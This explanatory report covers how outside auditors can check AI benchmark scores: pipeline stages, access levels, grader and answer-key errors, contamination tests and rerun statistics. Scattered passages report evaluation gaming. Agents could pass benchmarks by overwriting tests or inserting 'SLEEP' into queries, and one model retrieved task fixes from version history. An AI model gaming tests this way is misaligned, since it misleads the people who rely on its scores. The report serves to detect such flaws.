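# Auditing AI Evaluations Piece by Piece When Access Is Limited

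## What is an AI evaluation pipeline, and how much of it can an outside auditor see?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (the test items) with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and those scores influence which models people buy and deploy. Most of the strongest models today are closed, meaning the developer does not release the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour). An outside auditor checking whether a published score is true can therefore usually examine only part of what produced it.

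What produced it is an evaluation pipeline: everything that turns a model and a set of test items into a reported result. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the pipeline as a chain of functions, one inside another:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

From the inside out, D is the dataset of items, P turns them into prompts, I runs the model m on the prompts, E extracts an answer from each output and scores it, and A combines the scores into one number. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that one choice at one stage could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Effects that large usually mean a stage has failed completely. Other choices changed scores by a few points, which is still enough to reorder a ranking.

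### One score, six claims

In a hypothetical announcement, "model M scored 85% on a 500-item benchmark", which means it answered 425 items correctly. The announcement depends on six component claims, each a checkable statement about one part of the pipeline.

1. The items are sound. Every question has a defensible answer and the answer key contains it. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, ran an automated check on 998 of them, and confirmed 238 errors in the key. (Those were the suspicious questions, so 24% is no estimate for the benchmarks as a whole.) Ten wrong keys in 500 could shift M's score by two points.

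2. The harness ran as described. The harness is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, runs the tasks and collects the outputs. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Harnesses also have bugs. One of the cybersecurity benchmarks cut off each answer at the first line break, and the model Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its preliminary reasoning, so it returned nothing. Repairing this raised its score by 85.9 points.

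3. M produced the outputs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer has an incentive to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another.

4. The grader was right. The grader is the code, person or model that decides whether an output counts as correct. When Berriche and colleagues applied different answer-extraction rules to the same outputs, the scores of eight models changed, by 1.3 points at the median and 79.7 at worst.

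5. Nobody dropped any runs. Suppose M crashed on 40 items and the harness skipped them. Then 391 right out of 460 is 85%, while 391 out of 500 is 78.2%. Or suppose the developer ran the whole benchmark five times and published the best result.

6. The arithmetic holds. This is less trivial than it sounds. If M got 380 of 400 easy items right and 45 of 100 hard ones, the average over items is 85% and the average of the two parts is 70%. Both sums are correct, and the announcement has to specify which one it means.

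### What lies underneath

These claims treat M as a fixed object, which it isn't quite. The lowest level of the pipeline consists of operators, the basic computations of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. Chips round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect a model's output. They ran four small models in 12 hardware settings (two types of chip, two numbers of chips, three batch sizes), always having the model pick its most probable next token, a word or piece of a word. In principle that gives the same text every time. In one of their examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but in another the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model picked a different word and the two answers differed from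 there on.

For the least stable model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. Higher-precision arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation. These were small models, and the figure for M might be different, but an auditor who reruns a 500-item benchmark and gets a score one point away from the developer's learns very little from the difference.

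The serving software is one level up. It loads the weights and groups incoming requests into batches. As *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains, changing the batch size changes the order of the additions, and an auditor who sends queries over the internet cannot control the batch. Serving software can also malfunction. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models' answers for several weeks.

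The pipeline also includes the training run, which sets M's weights and determines whether M has already been exposed to the test items. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4 impressed people by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that the training data may have contained many TikZ animals.

### False results, and true results about the wrong thing

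If any of the six claims fails, the 85% may be false. Even if all six hold, the number can mislead. Berriche and colleagues found that in four of their eight benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions tested recall of facts. A model could truly score 85% on one of these and still be very poor at analysing an attack. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Cheating causes the same problem. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of models that search for the answers online or disable the checks they are failing. The grader's rule marks such answers correct, but the score no longer measures skill.

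The two kinds of error require different work from an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system. An auditor who checks that the 500 transcripts (records of each test run's prompts, outputs, tool calls and tool results) came from M is verifying, while one who writes new items and tests M on them is evaluating.

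A new evaluation is a rather imprecise way to verify a reported score. Say the auditor writes 100 fresh items and M gets 78 right. If M's true rate were 85%, the standard error on 100 items would be about 3.6 points, so 78 is about two standard errors low. The original score might have been inflated, or the new items might be harder. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit openly as a statistical test of this sort. The parties agree beforehand what to presume, who has to disprove it, and what rates of false accusation and false clearance to accept. This makes the reasoning explicit, but it doesn't show which of the six claims failed.

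### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can check depends on the access the developer gives. The standard terms for describing this access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024).

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to rerun the 500 items on M, or to reword them and check whether the score drops.

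Grey-box access adds some intermediate values, such as the model's probability for each possible next token. With these probabilities, an auditor can learn from a single query that M picks B on a multiple-choice item 62% of the time, instead of asking the question many times to estimate it.

White-box access covers the full model. The auditor can inspect its weights and internal activations and can fine-tune it (train it further). If M scores low on a test of a dangerous skill, the auditor can fine-tune it on a few examples to see whether it already had the skill. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor runs such procedures through an interface without getting a copy of the weights.

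Outside-the-box access covers the code, documentation, training data and logs around a model, as well as the developer's internal findings. For example, an auditor can search the training data for the 500 items.

It is tempting to read these as four rungs of a ladder, and for the first three that is fair. Outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor could hold every weight of M and have no idea how many runs the developer threw away. Matching the six component claims to the evidence that bears on them makes this plain:

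| Component claim | Where the evidence is | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The items are sound | Items, answer key, training data | Outside-the-box (less if the benchmark is public) |
| The harness ran as described | Harness code, settings, logs | Outside-the-box |
| M produced the outputs | Transcripts, and fresh outputs from M to compare | Black-box at least, plus the transcripts |
| The grader was right | Transcripts, answer key, grading rule | Outside-the-box |
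| Nobody dropped any runs | Complete record of runs | Outside-the-box |
| The arithmetic holds | Item-by-item scores | Outside-the-box |

An auditor needs the model for only one row. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) observe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that much of the published argument about access has concerned black-, grey- and white-box access to the model.

In practice, outside auditors get little access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published reports from developers and evaluators. It found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, limited information that they frequently couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Two respected testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5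 before its release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists black-box access as typical for independent researchers and grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors, but the description of trusted auditors' access looks generous given these findings.

### Why developers hold back, and why auditors ask

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, by an estimate that Bucknall and colleagues cite, and anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit of that spending. Even without the weights, outsiders can use token probabilities to infer details of a model's size and design. Details of safeguards can help people get around them. Audits can also raise privacy concerns. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency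 NTIA, gives the example of a system that makes loan recommendations, where a test for discrimination might require applicants' personal data. Bucknall and colleagues add a less respectable motive, that keeping training data secret makes it harder to sue over.

Auditors also need to keep their test items private, because every item sent to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, where the developer could record it and later train on it. For this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test gave OpenAI's o3 model only their "semi-private" items and withheld the fully private ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US standards agency NIST has since started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Bucknall and colleagues call the general situation a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something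 that the other has good reason to withhold.

The first reason to give outside auditors more access is conflict of interest, since a developer that evaluates its own model benefits from a good result. Casper and colleagues add three technical reasons. Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Queries also don't let an auditor study a content filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test items can change M's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

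Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that an output definitely came from the system under audit, whereas code and documents are less conclusive evidence of how the system behaves. The same black-box test also keeps working when the developer changes its training methods. But they accept that black-box testing can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, so they and Casper's group disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. NTIA's view that the access required depends on the question seems right, and experiments by Goyal and colleagues support it, since deeper access helped a great deal on some audit tasks and little on others.

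To address developers' concerns about access, Casper and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces, supervised work on the developer's premises, and confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. They note that staff who leave for a competitor may be a bigger source of leaks than auditors. Secure enclaves, hardware that isolates a computation, might eventually protect both the developer and the auditor. The fear of stolen weights is an objection to white-box access, but the table above mostly lists logs, code and scores. Developers may have other reasons for refusing to share those, which they have to argue separately. For example, transcripts of a bioweapons test are hazardous in themselves, and a harness can reveal prompting methods that competitors would like to have.

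### Hash commitments

A party that has to keep a file secret for now can use a simple cryptographic method called a hash commitment, in which it publishes a short fingerprint of the file early and the file itself later. A hash function can compute such a fingerprint for any file. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

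Suppose the auditor writes 500 private items and publishes their fingerprint on Monday. The developer runs M on Tuesday. On Friday the auditor reveals the items, and the developer recomputes their fingerprint. If it matches, the auditor did not add harder questions after seeing M's answers. The developer can likewise publish a fingerprint of its transcripts on the day of the run and hand over the files when the auditor arrives.

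Outsiders can guess a short secret from its fingerprint. If the file contains only a percentage, for example, someone can try every whole number from 0 to 100 until the fingerprint matches, so the usual practice is to add a long random string to the file first. Forged transcripts also produce a valid fingerprint. And a developer that ran the benchmark five times could publish a fingerprint for only the best run. To guard against that, the developer has to commit to the items, the harness version and the number of runs before any run starts, and there has to be an independent record of how many runs took place. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already advises evaluators to record the code's "commit hash", a fingerprint of the exact version of the software. That helps others reproduce the result, but the evaluator can still change the fingerprint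 as long as it stays in the evaluator's own files.

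## Can a benchmark be verified without access to the model?

Two of the six component claims behind model M's 85% are that the items are sound and that the grader is right. Both are largely about the benchmark, so an auditor who has the items, the answer key and the grading code can check most of this without querying M. If the benchmark is public, the auditor doesn't need the developer's permission either. To check whether the grader marked M's answers correctly, the auditor still needs the transcripts, but a grader that fails on other answers will probably fail on M's too.

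### Running answers of known quality

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should score about zero. (An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools.) *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this check on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. On these tasks, the grader passes an agent if it leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

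The opposite check is to run a known-good solution, which should pass every time. If it fails, something in the task or its software environment is broken. In OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the live websites they relied on had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on that part of the test by 28 points. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, because they don't run reliably on its machines (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

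A passing reference solution doesn't show that the tests accept other correct solutions, because the same person often writes both the solution and the tests. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so the reference solution passes but an equally good solution with a different function name fails. To find this kind of fault, an auditor needs a second correct solution written by someone who hasn't seen the first.

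An auditor can also look for flaws in a benchmark by trying to cheat. SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. Replacing each test with the assertion that 1 equals 1 gave a score of 100%. CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, detected one type of database attack by looking for the command SLEEP in a log, so an agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in its query. This inflated scores by 32.5 points.

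Zhu and colleagues turned such checks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it, and seven had graders that didn't reliably track success. All ten had gaps in how they reported results. Because a checklist can't measure how much a fault changes a score, the team also ran experiments like those above.

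### Re-solving items

Running a reference solution doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. For a physics question, for example, someone has to solve the problem again, preferably before looking at the answer key.

Suppose experts re-solve 100 randomly chosen items out of the 500 and find six whose answer keys reject correct answers. The best estimate of the whole benchmark's error rate is then 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%. If they had found no faults, an error rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible.

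If the 6% figure is accurate, the key rejects correct answers on 30 of the 500 items, and a perfect model scores 470, or 94%. Model A, which scored 93%, could have earned all 465 of its points on the 470 sound items. Model B, which scored 95%, has 475 points, more than a perfect model would get, so it must have matched at least five of the key's wrong answers. It may have been lucky, made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, or had the key in its training data. In the extreme case, B matched all 30 wrong answers and got only 445 sound items right, which would make it weaker than A if A got 465. The two scores can't distinguish these cases, so the gap between them is very weak evidence that B is better. Each score also has a standard error of about one point. The same errors in the key would matter far less in a comparison between scores of 50% and 70%.

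### Testing the grader

An auditor can test a grader in the same way as a benchmark, by giving it answers whose correctness experts have already settled. The set should include correct answers in unusual forms, wrong answers that look right, and blanks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem from PHYBench, a physics benchmark, where the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model zero. Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader, and the one in WebArena, a test of using websites, accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose right answer was "N/A".

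Suppose the auditor collects 200 answers and compares the grader's verdicts with an expert's:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Grader rejects | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%, which sounds good. But a grader that accepted everything would agree with the expert on 85%. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

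κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the grader and the expert accepted answers independently, each at its usual rate. The grader accepts 90% of answers and the expert 85%, so by chance they would both accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% and both reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. That makes p_e = 0.78 and κ = (0.90 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.55. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and the grader that accepts everything gets 0.

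Kappa doesn't show which way the errors go, so an auditor should report the two error rates as well. This grader rejects 3% of correct answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, so it would give a score of 90% when the true score is 85%. Kappa also changes with the share of wrong answers in the test set, even for the same grader, so the test answers should resemble what M is likely to produce.

### Where auditors look for errors

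Re-solving items takes a lot of work, so most large audits start with the items that strong models fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such audit. OpenAI had already cleaned up this benchmark in 2024, when it had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older version and kept 500. By February 2026 the best scores were around 80% and barely rising, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every fault they reported.

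OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be materially flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it didn't include. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect model would score about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

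This way of choosing tasks is biased. Tasks that models fail can reveal tests that reject correct work, but tests that accept bad work are mostly found in tasks that models pass. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found such lenient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Auditing only failures will nearly always make models look better than their scores, which favors developers.

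Random sampling avoids the problem. OpenAI's February post recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks from that benchmark, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. For example, one task was to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. In another task, the tests required a wrong answer.

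OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and AI agents and human engineers reviewed the flagged tasks independently of each other. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final call, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The engineers were also more than twice as likely to report lenient tests. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the true rate could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

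The most thorough audit of 2026 is probably the one by Ansari and colleagues, physicists based mainly at Yale. They examined six physics benchmarks, matching each question to a specialist in its subfield, and sorted 308 apparent model errors by cause. The benchmark was at fault in 194 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in 19.

The corrected scores need care, however. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed 86 questions as defective. They had reviewed only the questions that this model failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. The model went from about 96 right answers out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the rise comes entirely from the smaller denominator. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but this way of choosing them favours GPT-5.6-Sol, because defective questions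 that it happened to pass stayed in. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3 points.

The result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, is stronger evidence. The experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not a model had failed them. They repaired 29, dropped one and kept the same grader. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### Automated audits

Few auditors can recruit dozens of physicists, but language models can now do part of the reading. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates of 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment.

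Some of these reported faults will be false. To find out how many, Wang and colleagues ran their tool on the slightly older Opus 4.6 and compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The tool found 14 of them. It reported 24 faults on those tasks, and 58% matched a fix, though some of the rest may be real faults that the maintainers missed. A tool like this is good for deciding which items a human should look at first. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar tool, BenchGuard, and says that its findings still need an expert's decision.

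Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can find suspicious answer keys without anyone reading the questions. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If strong models fail an item that weak models pass, the key is probably wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that 81% of the items flagged by such an indicator were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method needs answers from many models, but M doesn't have to be one of them.

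### Contamination

Even a benchmark with perfect answer keys can give a misleading score if M's training data contains test items or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. Contamination depends on both the benchmark and the model, so checking the benchmark alone can't rule it out. The most direct check is to search the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that this is impossible for many proprietary models, and that finding an item in the data doesn't prove that it affected the model's answer.

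The alternative is to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a neat test that relies on the arbitrary order of items in most benchmarks. A model should assign the published order a higher probability than other orders only if it has memorised the file.

For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the test goes like this:

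1. Divide the file into 50 consecutive blocks of 20 items.
2. Ask the model for the log-probability of each block's text in the published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block about 50 times, and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order. This gives one difference, s, for each block.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the mean of the 50 differences is above zero by more than chance would explain.

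Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets, each appearing between one and 100 times. For sets that appeared at least ten times, their contamination test gave p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme without contamination) below one in ten billion. The test did not detect sets that appeared once, and it became reliable at around four copies.

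The test is weak against closed models, mainly because the auditor must obtain the model's probability for text that the auditor supplies. That is a type of grey-box access, despite the "black box" in the title. Interfaces to closed models often return only text, or probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates. The test also detects only verbatim copies in the published order, so a developer that shuffled or paraphrased the items before training would pass. The published order must also be arbitrary. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge benchmark, because their test flagged those files even for models that could not have seen them.

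Newer detectors are often wrong too. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of them on open models and checked the verdicts against what the developers had disclosed about training. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One method compares the suspect items with similar items the model can't have seen. It wrongly flagged parts of MMLU as training data for OLMo 2, perhaps because the two groups of items differed in style or difficulty. All three methods also need token probabilities. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace disclosure of the training data.

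A negative result is especially hard to interpret. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest contaminated fraction of a benchmark that a test will catch 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. If e is 0.5 and M's benchmark has 500 items, α is about 22%. If a developer had trained on 50 of those items, the test would usually miss it. The formula is rough. It failed in all nine cases where Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes, and they recommend simulating the actual test instead. Still, an auditor's finding of "no evidence of contamination" is not very informative without an estimate of this kind.

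Evidence that a model saw a benchmark in training is easier to get, sometimes with black-box access alone. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three closed models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details the models could only know from training. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini did so when given little more than a task's ID.

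Known errors in a benchmark can also help show whether a model has seen the answer key, because a model that keeps giving the key's wrong answers probably has. Land found a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) that agreed with the wrong labels on mislabelled items 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Similarly, GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software. An auditor who has already found the errors in the key can run this test with little extra work.

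Models can also look up the answers during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the web in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. An auditor can check for this weakness without any model by searching the test environment for the solution.

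### Private test sets

The obvious defence against contamination is to keep the items secret. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues for prevention over detection, since detection can reveal contamination but can't rule it out. It lists private sets, encrypted test files and canary strings, which are unusual markers that let developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. Canary strings only work if developers choose to filter. Private sets don't need the developer's cooperation, at least until someone tests a closed model, which means sending the items to the developer's servers.

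But secrecy also keeps out people who would find mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and after second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the estimate at 7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version a month later corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

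Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders could hardly have discovered it, because only twelve problems are public. Someone who checked all twelve and found no errors could rule out only error rates above about 22%, and only if Epoch AI had picked the problems at random. OpenAI, whose models the benchmark scores, also funded it and has access to some problems that competitors and outside auditors can't see.

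CritPt, one of the six physics benchmarks in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, publishes its problems but not its answers, so the auditors had to derive their own solutions, which they did for 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 with the original wording, graded against the auditors' answers, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. The 14 missing problems can't explain the difference, because even if every published success had been among the 56, the model's score on those would have been about 40%. Ansari and colleagues attribute the difference to the original evaluation, and their findings on the other benchmarks make this plausible. But outsiders can't confirm it, because they can't compare the two sets of answers.

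An auditor can verify the items in a public benchmark but should assume that M may have seen them. For a private benchmark, the auditor has to trust the owner's review, and FrontierMath's record suggests that this trust should be limited. The sensible compromise is for the owner to show the whole set to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement and publish a random sample once it is no longer in use. The experts don't need access to M, so their review doesn't put the developer's trade secrets at risk. Keeping the items from the developer while M answers them is harder and requires some form of double-blind testing.

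## Can a reported score be checked by re-running it or reading the logs?

Even if the items are sound and the grader is accurate, M may not have scored 85%. The auditor can check the score by rerunning the benchmark or by reading the transcripts and other logs of the original run. A rerun requires a working copy of the rest of the pipeline, and reading the logs requires the developer to share them.

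### What a rerun has to match

To re-run an evaluation, the auditor needs the developer's exact prompts, tools, sampling settings, time and token limits, and version of M. A small omission can change the score a lot. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on two settings in its API, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

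OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but the benchmark's organisers got a similar result with a later model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one using OpenAI's settings, both at maximum reasoning effort. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score. Its co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. An auditor who reran M with the wrong harness could easily accuse an honest developer of inflating its score.

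Harness effects are often much smaller than this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most published comparisons use one run per harness, so they can't separate the harness's effect from chance. They ran seven models through three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, and also repeated runs with the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of task outcomes changed when they swapped the harness, and the median was the same when they reran it unchanged. On a larger set of tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

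There were exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it didn't continue answers that hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points above one of those two. An auditor therefore can't measure a harness's effect on another model and subtract it from M's score.

Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working in a command line, under six resource settings with the same Claude model and harness. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks with methods that need a lot of memory. Anthropic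 advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

Developers and evaluators rarely document the harness and settings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results in 31 reporting formats and found that, averaged over the formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The auditor will usually have to ask the developer for the harness and settings. Confirming that the model behind the interface is really M is a separate problem.

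### How large a gap is suspicious?

Suppose the auditor matches everything, reruns 200 of the items, and M gets 158 right, or 79%. The standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 points for the original run and 2.9 for the rerun. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for comparing two independent scores, which here yields a standard error of √(1.6² + 2.9²) ≈ 3.3 points for the difference:

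z = (85 − 79) / 3.3 ≈ 1.8

Significance at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.96, so the gap could well be due to chance. If the auditor reruns all 500 items and again gets 79%, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and z rises to about 2.5, which is significant.

But this calculation treats the two runs as if they used different questions. If the developer shares its item-by-item scores, the auditor can compare the runs on each item:

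| | Rerun: right | Rerun: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 380 | 45 | 425 |
| Original: wrong | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

The runs agree on 440 items. If nothing about M or the setup had changed, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor would expect about 30 losses and 30 gains. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

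z = (45 − 15) / √(45 + 15) ≈ 3.9

A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 10,000 reruns. Pairing helps because a score depends partly on how hard the test's questions are. Both runs used the same questions, so that source of uncertainty cancels. Three-quarters of the 60 changed answers went against M, which is suspicious. The number of changes isn't suspicious in itself, since 12% is close to the rate that Liu and Han saw in plain reruns of hard tasks.

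Even so, z = 3.9 doesn't prove that the developer lied. The developer may have updated M since the original run, or the auditor may have allowed less memory.

Averaging several reruns removes some of the luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even with the temperature set to zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour. According to a summary of the group's calculations in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

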